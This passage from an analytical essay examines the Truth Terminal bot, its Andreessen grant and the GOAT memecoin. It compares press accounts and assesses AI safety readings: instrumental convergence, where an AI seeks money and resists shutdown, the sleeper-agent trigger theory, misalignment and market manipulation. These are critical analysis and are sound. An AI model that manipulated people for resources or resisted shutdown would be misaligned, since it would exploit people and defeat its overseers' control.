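AMBCrypto printed part of this statement, but first told readers that the grant had partly helped the bot's "escape plan through the GOAT memecoin". A week later, the episode summary for Andreessen and Horowitz's podcast said the funding had "inspired the creation" of GOAT. This does not strictly contradict his denial, since a person can inspire something without taking part in it. But it gave the grant a direct role in the coin's origin that the anonymous creator is not known to have confirmed, and other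 outlets could cite the donor's own podcast as the source.

### The AI as the subject of the sentence

In July, the headlines were about Andreessen giving money. By October, they were about chatbots that "spawn" a cult and "birth" an empire, and Truth Terminal "turns" $50,000 into $3.9 million. A headline needs a short subject and a strong verb, and the bot was the strangest character in the story. But "turns" and "trading" imply that the bot decided on purchases and made them. The headlines leave out the person who created the coin, the people who gave it away and the man who managed the wallet.

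CryptoRank's full headline, which goes on to announce the first AI millionaire, is about as long as "Strangers Send $3.9 Million in Memecoins to Wallet That AI Bot's Creator Manages," so lack of space is not much of an excuse for its wording.

The verb affects a headline's accuracy more than the subject does. Squiffs' headline also makes the AI the subject, but "adopts" is a reasonable description of endorsing someone else's coin, though "sentient" has no support. CoinDesk made traders the subject and described them as baiting the bot, which is closer to what happened. Yet it wrote in its opening sentence that the bot persuaded people to put millions into a token "it was trained to endorse", when Ayrey had trained the model months before GOAT existed.

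The way the press told the story affected people with money at stake. GOAT fell after the account's misspelt post of 20 October, and BeInCrypto blamed the fall on suspicions that a person controlled the account. CoinDesk had reported four days earlier that Ayrey approved the posts before publication, and Know Your Meme had described his role in July. Many buyers had evidently bought the token believing that the account was more independent than Ayrey or the more careful reports had claimed.

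### The sceptics

Protos was the most persistent critic. Its first article called the viral version "fake news" and suggested the story spread because it confirmed the hopes and fears of several groups, including memecoin traders and people who want AI to advance faster.

A later Protos article, *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website*, tested the claims against one task. Ayrey had said that the bot created a website for GOAT and co-registered its domain name. According to Protos, the attempt to register the name with GoDaddy relied on Ayrey's two-factor authentication, a second security check at login. A person then had to contact GoDaddy about a fault in the settings that direct visitors to the site. Before that happened, a hacker apparently took over the site and used it to steal from people the bot's posts had attracted.

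The episode shows that the bot was working through a person's accounts and that people had to step in when something broke. It shows less about the model's abilities than the headline suggests. Two-factor authentication is supposed to keep out everyone except the account holder, so even a very capable program would have needed Ayrey's help or his credentials.

Protos also described the wider trend as "AI-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. Its main example was ai16z, an investment fund whose name parodies Andreessen's firm. The fund claimed to be fully managed by an AI called "Marc AIndreessen", but a man known as Shaw had created and owned it. The fund's assets peaked at around $96 million and fell to $37 million within about a day. Protos blamed Truth Terminal for starting this wave of marketing, and the timing makes some influence likely.

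The sceptics also made mistakes. Protos wrongly accused Ayrey of hiding his role, and its article about the website mocked people who believed in the bot while repeating the myth that it traded, calling it a "crypto-trading AI bot". DL News was more precise, reporting that Ayrey had confirmed in July that he created the bot's Bitcoin wallet. This supports the view that he held the key from the start.

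### What each report told its readers

The table compares what the main reports said about human control and where they looked for evidence.

| Report | Did a person approve the posts? | Who held the money? | Evidence beyond Ayrey and Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know Your Meme, July 2024 | Yes, Ayrey curated them | Not stated | Questions to the bot |
| International Business Times, July 2024 | Yes, Ayrey filtered them | "AI bot's wallet" | Reactions on X |
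| Squiffs, October 2024 | Not stated; mentions "operators" | The AI | Market data |
| Toohey, October 2024 | Not stated | The AI | A YouTuber and Cointelegraph |
| CoinDesk, October 2024 | Yes, before publication | Not stated for the grant | Market data |
| Ettinger, October 2024 | Ayrey supervised them | "the bot—or to Ayrey" | Wallet transfers and sceptics on X |
| DL News, October 2024 | Ayrey monitored them | A wallet that Ayrey created | Market data and the viral post |
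| Protos, October 2024 | Ayrey curated them | Ayrey | None cited |
| Andreessen and Horowitz, October 2024 | No, the bot posted "independently" | The bot | None cited |
| Walker for the BBC, October 2025 | Yes, Ayrey chose among answers | A planned non-profit would own the wallets | A cognitive scientist and a cryptocurrency investigator |

Ettinger and DL News both asked Ayrey for comment but had not heard back when they published. They relied instead on public records and his posts, which helped them avoid the simplest version of the story.

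Walker is the only writer in the table who covered the episode both at the start and long afterwards. His Know Your Meme article appeared within a day of the payment and gave Ayrey's role one sentence. The title of his BBC feature, published fifteen months later, began "An AI became a crypto millionaire", but the feature explained how Ayrey chose among the bot's possible answers and why he refused to let it post alone. Walker also found outside sources on the nature of language models and the takeover of Ayrey's X account, but he still relied largely on Ayrey for information about the bot's training and the selection of its posts.

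## How AI safety writers and their critics read it

Long before Truth Terminal existed, AI safety researchers worried that a capable AI system would try to get money, whatever its builders wanted it to do. Suppose a system's only goal is to plant trees. Money would buy land and seedlings, and more computing power would improve its plans. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't plant trees after that. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems would also have reason to seek money and computing power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would converge on the same means. Even a system that could only write might raise money by persuading people to give it some.

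The argument applies to systems that choose actions to advance a goal. A language model can write about wanting money without choosing actions this way, because it imitates people, who often write about wanting money. Truth Terminal posted about its release and what its needs would cost, and Andreessen then sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Most of the disagreement over the episode is about whether Truth Terminal was doing more than imitating, and whether that matters if people pay anyway.

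### Little comment in July 2024

AI safety writers said little about the grant at the time. The X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes posted a thread about it on 10 July, which had just over 1,000 likes three months later, according to Know Your Meme.

Mowshowitz mentioned the grant in "The Lighter Side", the humorous section at the end of his weekly newsletter. He was sorry that Andreessen had not sent exactly one bitcoin, and called the exchange "a vision of certain aspects of the future". Earlier in the same issue, he made a serious argument that if AI systems can outcompete humans, and everyone lets them compete freely for resources or control, humans will probably not survive or stay in charge. He did not connect this with the grant, and Truth Terminal was not outcompeting humans, since it needed a person to approve its jokes.

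These two reactions are too few to show what AI safety researchers in general thought. The wider discussion began in October, after GOAT made the bot rich on paper.

### The scenario "doomers" feared

The viral post of 15 October came from the same X account as the July thread. It described the episode as exactly what "doomers" feared: a strongly goal-driven language model that charms many people into acting for it and giving it resources.

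This reading could be right even if people supervise the bot's posts and hold its money. If a model is funny enough, one person may run its software, another may pay its bills and strangers may advertise it, all for their own reasons. Ayrey has encouraged this view. He told Walker that the bot "seduced" the $50,000 out of Andreessen, and has said it also persuaded him to act on its behalf.

But the post also described the model as manipulating people, which implies that it chose its words to get something from them. Nobody has shown that Truth Terminal made jokes because they would bring in money. Fine-tuning had made it produce that kind of joke whether or not anyone paid, and Ayrey chose which ones to publish.

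In the LessWrong reconstruction, posted in November 2024, a user called crvr fr treats the story as a "warning shot", a small failure that shows how a much larger one could happen. The user applies three technical terms that are easier to check against the facts than the viral post's general alarm.

### Was it a sleeper agent?

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, then switches to a hidden behaviour. Researchers have built such models on purpose. The July newsletter in which Mowshowitz mentioned the grant also covers one such experiment, which used news of events after the model's training as the trigger. Models could tell past events from future ones with more than 95 percent accuracy.

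In the LessWrong post, crvr fr bases the claim about Truth Terminal on the account's timeline. Late on 5 July, the day the account announced its switch to 4chan, it used the words "shit" and "goat" for the first time. Just after midnight on 8 July, a user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". About three hours later the bot replied with its first mention of Goatse, and it kept returning to the subject. crvr fr suggests that the trigger was related to 4chan but admits that the mechanism is unclear.

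A simpler explanation is that Ayrey had trained the model on a paper about the Goatse religion, so it was likely to bring the subject up eventually. If each post had a 1 percent chance of mentioning Goatse, for example, the account would get through 100 posts without a mention about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Once the bot had mentioned it, replies about it would have become part of what the model read, making further mentions more likely. Ayrey may also have rejected earlier posts about Goatse.

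The persona also seems to have been active in private. *AI #86* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduces an account by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who built the interface in which Ayrey continued his conversations with Claude. Janus recalls that Truth Terminal was obscene from the start and immediately asked for more freedom to act in the world. If that is right, its public account came to resemble what people close to the project had already seen, and the model itself did not change in July.

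To show that a trigger existed, someone would have to run the July model many times on prompts that differed only in the suspected phrase. No one is known to have done this, so "sleeper agent" is at best a guess.

### Was it misaligned?

crvr fr calls an AI system aligned if its goals really match its creators' intentions. By that standard, Ayrey's training went wrong, because he wanted a thoughtful double and got an obscene one. Janus describes the result as "aggressively misaligned" and says it surprised everyone. Ayrey responded by giving the bot "tutoring" sessions with Claude Opus to improve its behavior. According to Janus, Claude took the job seriously only after learning that it was partly responsible for Truth Terminal's existence.

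Truth Terminal did not turn out as Ayrey planned, but he published it anyway and built a project around its bad behaviour. In *AI #86*, Mowshowitz calls the misalignment "a feature" because an aligned bot would not have been funny. A crude post that Ayrey approved in July therefore matched what he wanted by then.

The LessWrong post uses "alignment" inconsistently. It treats the bot's promise to stay "aligned with my core goals" as relevant to the alignment problem, but the bot meant its own goals, not Ayrey's. The post later attributes the market's reaction to the bot's "alignment with its given objectives", so it presents the same behaviour as both misalignment and alignment. It also reports that the bot answered Andreessen with plans for a Goatse film. The priced list that reporters quoted contains no film, so crvr fr probably confused that list with the plan for an imaginary $5 million.

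The mock religion is more interesting for AI safety than the post suggests, because it came from a commercial model that Ayrey had prompted but not retrained. Janus stresses that Claude Opus had served ordinary users for months without a single problematic incident that Janus knew of, and concludes that language models can have strange tendencies their developers never intended.

This conclusion has better support than the sleeper-agent claim, although Ayrey had encouraged the strangeness. In his prompt, he told the two copies of Claude to let their imaginations run free in a safe environment and gave them a "safeword" to use if the conversation became too much. Few customers use a chatbot that way, which may be why the company's ordinary users had not reported anything similar.

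### Did it manipulate a market?

Market manipulation normally means deliberately misleading traders about price or demand, for example through fake trades or false statements. Truth Terminal's endorsement helped raise the price of GOAT, but a public figure who praises a coin does the same. The LessWrong post concedes that the effect did not come from any "desire" of the AI. Without an intention to mislead, "influence" is the better word. Any question of intent would concern the people who approved the posts or traded on them.

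crvr fr's other example is a coin called Russell, which gained 30 percent within hours of an endorsement on 21 October. The endorsement is a plausible cause. But GOAT had lost nearly 60 percent the day before over a spelling mistake, so a 30 percent move was not extraordinary for a memecoin. A convincing study would compare the coins that the bot endorsed with similar coins that it ignored.

The post then describes a scenario in which the investment company BlackRock, which manages about $10 trillion, connects its trading software to a popular bot and profits from the price movements the bot causes. Truth Terminal is not a small-scale example of this because it could not trade. A company that set up such a system on purpose would be using AI to manipulate the market, which laws against manipulation already cover. An AI that discovered the strategy without instructions would be a harder case.

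### A story about people

By October Mowshowitz had given the story a full section of his newsletter, but he wrote that it was "not as scary as it might look at first glance". He found little intelligence in it apart from Ayrey's. He was not trying to please Andreessen, whom he criticised in the same issue for responding to a modest proposal on company transparency with an attack on the whole AI safety movement.

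He attributed the bot's wealth to cryptocurrency traders paying for attention. A human comedian with the same followers and obsession might well have received the same gifts. The X user whom Ettinger quoted on the source of the money similarly wrote that the AI "didn't plan or manipulate anyone". The grant is even easier to explain this way, since rich people have long given money to artists who amuse them.

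*The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) makes the best case for seeing the episode as an early sign of something larger. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, says the story is not about AIs acting alone. He calls Ayrey "the agent's agent" because Ayrey acts for the bot after consulting it. But he also calls the episode a "harbinger" of an economy full of AI agents.

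Lazar argues that people designed markets and other institutions around human strengths and weaknesses. AI agents will have different ones, and he expects them to probe the rules for loopholes much as security testers probe software. Truth Terminal changed his idea of what these agents would be like. He notes that people once imagined economic AIs as cold calculators, but they now seem just as likely to be "countercultural edgelords". Their effects on one another would be even harder to predict, and he fears new versions of the sudden crashes that high-speed trading programs have caused.

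Part of Lazar's evidence is that several AI accounts were involved in the rise of GOAT. Fi, another AI persona on X, exchanged posts with Truth Terminal, and swarms of bots were promoting coins about whatever was popular. Lazar does not estimate how much of the buying came from bots, and he acknowledges that a person created the coin. None of this applies to the grant, which Andreessen alone gave after a conversation he had joined himself.

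The grant shows that a person may give a substantial sum to an AI persona that cannot do much. Software could take over Ayrey's tasks, such as approving posts and sending payments, and donors would not need to become more generous. This is the most convincing reason to see the grant as an early sign. The grant is evidence of how people treat AI personas, but only weak evidence that AIs will want people's money.

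### Ayrey's demonstration

Ayrey also presents the project as a warning, a "shot across the bow" from the future, though he staged it partly as art. In October 2024 he described it as a study of "memetic contagion" (the spread of ideas from person to person, like a disease) and of the unlikely but serious dangers of machines that generate ideas endlessly without supervision. He told TechCrunch that stable AI personas can arise by accident, raise their own funds and spread ideas that affect the real world.

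One part of his demonstration works well. A joke religion from a conversation between two copies of Claude led to a coin that people bought with real money, which shows that a machine's idea can spread widely even if the bot isn't independent.

However, Ayrey helped the idea along at almost every stage before the coin appeared, so the project is weak evidence of what unsupervised machines would do. He also has an interest in the project being seen as important, because his research lab raised money based on related ideas.

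He bases his proposed remedy on the same theory. Developers train new models on text from the internet, so "the memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls", he told CIP. He wants to publish several trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) of hopeful writing so that future models will learn good tendencies. TechCrunch reports that he compares friendly bots to the good bacteria in a gut.

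Producing one trillion tokens in a year would take about 1.4 million bot accounts, if each posted 40 times a day at 50 tokens per post. AI companies also filter their training data and might discard most of this text. Longer documents would be more efficient than posts, but Ayrey would still have to show that the text changed how a model behaved.

Pirate Wires draws a more optimistic lesson from Ayrey's mistake. It calls the hope that a few companies can lock AI down a fantasy, and suggests that Ayrey may be a step ahead in learning to align an AI because he now knows how to misalign one. The first point has some merit, since anyone could download a Llama model and retrain it as Ayrey did. The second is much weaker, because misaligning a model by accident does not teach someone how to align one. Ayrey could have learned more by correcting his code, training a second model on the data he had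 intended to use and comparing the two, but he has not reported doing so.

Lazar also suggests, borrowing an idea from the anonymous AI researcher ampdot, that episodes like this can inoculate a society, because small shocks help it find its weak points before larger ones arrive. He therefore opposes simply banning AI agents from the economy. He also asks the mostly anonymous researchers behind such projects to publish their methods so that others can separate real findings from showmanship.

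### Fraud to come

Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, focuses more on who receives the money than on what the bot wants. He told Walker that the project shows how people will soon use such tools "to convince people to send their owners money." He expects cybercriminals to be among the first to force everyone else to deal with AIs. Walker adds that Munger was not accusing Ayrey of anything illegal.

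The facts of the grant fit this interpretation well. The bot asked for money, Andreessen paid, and the bot's owner most likely held the key to the wallet. Munger's argument works even if the model has no goals, because the owner's goals are enough. A swindler would not need an especially persuasive model either. If a cheap automated account reached two million people and only one in 10,000 sent $50, it would take in $10,000.

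But fraud requires deception, and Andreessen was not an obvious victim. He knew he was talking to a bot, questioned its maker privately and understood that Ayrey would receive the money. He does not seem to regret it. A better example of the danger is an experiment that Walker also mentions, in which University of Zurich researchers ran AI bots on a Reddit forum, without telling its users, to test whether the bots could change people's political views. The results suggested that they could be influential.

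Ayrey agrees with much of Munger's warning. He told Walker that others would enter the field "just doing it as a grift". Lazar also expects people with worse intentions to deploy the next wave of agents. If they are right, rules about disclosure and fraud may prevent more of the most immediate harm than research into whether models have goals.

### An audience that wanted to believe

The cognitive scientist Fabian Stelzer compares the public to an audience that wants to suspend its disbelief. He told Walker that people pretend the bot is more real than it is, and that this is useful practice for a time when such a thing might be real.

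This explains Andreessen's behaviour better than any theory of manipulation. He admitted that his payment amounted to sending money to Ayrey, but still said he had negotiated with the bot. A theatregoer can similarly worry about Hamlet while knowing an actor is playing him. The same idea explains why AI enthusiasts enjoyed the exchange even though Ayrey had said he filtered the posts.

It explains the coin's buyers less well. Some were speculators who did not care what was true, but many sold when a typing error made them suspect that a human was the author. People who were knowingly pretending would have had little reason to sell, unless they wanted to do so before other holders panicked.

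Stelzer also argues that today's models have no desires, partly because nothing happens inside them between prompts. That may be right about their inner lives, but it does not settle whether they can pursue a goal. A chess program can be idle during its opponent's turn and still play to win over a whole game. Truth Terminal's posts and stored conversations could likewise carry a theme from one session to the next. The safety argument is about what a system does, so it could apply to a machine that feels nothing.

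### Four tests of resource acquisition

Safety researchers worry about AIs that acquire resources, which is different from a person raising money with an AI's help. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the model's words caused the payment, whether the model sought money repeatedly and without prompting, whether it could spend the money, and whether anyone would have paid it without its maker.

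The model's words helped cause the payment. Andreessen paid because the posts amused him, and he made his offer during a conversation with the account. Ayrey, a New Zealand web designer, would probably not have received $50,000 if he had asked Andreessen for it directly. Ayrey selected the posts, so it is hard to say how typical they were of the model, but the model still had to write something funny for him to select.

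The evidence that the bot sought money on its own is mixed. It gave its plan for $5 million in answer to a question from Ayrey, and its budget in answer to one from Andreessen. Janus says the bot had the idea of making a memecoin "from the beginning", but does not say what prompted the idea. Janus was also writing from memory in October, when a memecoin had just made the bot famous.

The bot was not very persistent in public after it was paid. In the three months between the grant and GOAT, crvr fr found only one post about launching a token, to be called $TRUTH. A system determined to raise money would probably have kept asking, especially when a billionaire had just said yes. Ayrey may have held back further requests, though, and the goals the bot listed in Infinite Backrooms did include raising $5 million. By October 2025 its website also listed investing in "stocks and real estate" as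 a goal. The bot wrote about money repeatedly over the years, but there is no good evidence of a sustained campaign to get it.

The bot almost certainly could not spend the grant without help, since Ayrey most likely held the key. Lazar notes that many people tried to trick the bot into sending them funds, and calls this pointless because it could act only through Ayrey. If Andreessen's story about the image tool is accurate, the bot's text did influence at least one purchase, though a person still decided whether to make it.

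The payment would not have happened without Ayrey, who approved every reply and published the plan that caught Andreessen's attention. The model was also necessary, but as part of Ayrey's project.

The episode therefore clearly meets only the test about the model's words. This still matters because persuasion was supposed to be one way for an AI without hands or a bank account to get money. Truth Terminal lacked a steady pursuit of money and the power to use it, but developers can give an AI both.

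### Agents that control their own money

Later writers have sometimes overstated Truth Terminal's independence. *Trustless Autonomy*, a 2025 paper by Hu and colleagues on AI agents that hold their own cryptocurrency, describes it as the first such agent, a chatbot that "independently manages" its X account and its wallet. According to Ayrey's own statements, it managed neither independently. *Ode to Tunnel Vision*, a LessWrong post from 2025 or later, repeats the passage without correcting it. The mistake matters because the paper starts its history of independent agents with Truth Terminal, even though a person was still approving the bot's posts more than a year after the grant.

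The LessWrong writer was alarmed to find no discussion of such agents on the forum, but admitted that they might have missed it. The writer also cited a total value of $10 billion for these projects in December 2024, which was the market value of coins connected with the agents. It greatly overstates what the agents themselves could spend, as the $150 million figure did for Truth Terminal.

Some of the later agents act without a person approving each step. On Spore.fun, a platform Hu also studied, an agent creates a memecoin, uses the early proceeds to pay for its own computing, advertises itself on X, and produces a new agent once its coin reaches a set value. According to the study, all of these stages took place. The software runs in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. A Spore.fun agent can therefore spend what it raises, unlike Truth Terminal. But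 its makers wrote the rule that it must earn money or be deleted, so its pursuit of money is not evidence that an AI with some other goal would start looking for funds.

These agents also remain easy to stop or rob. One developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* said most would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside services. The LessWrong post mentions AIXBT, an agent that transferred a large amount of cryptocurrency after a hacker broke in.
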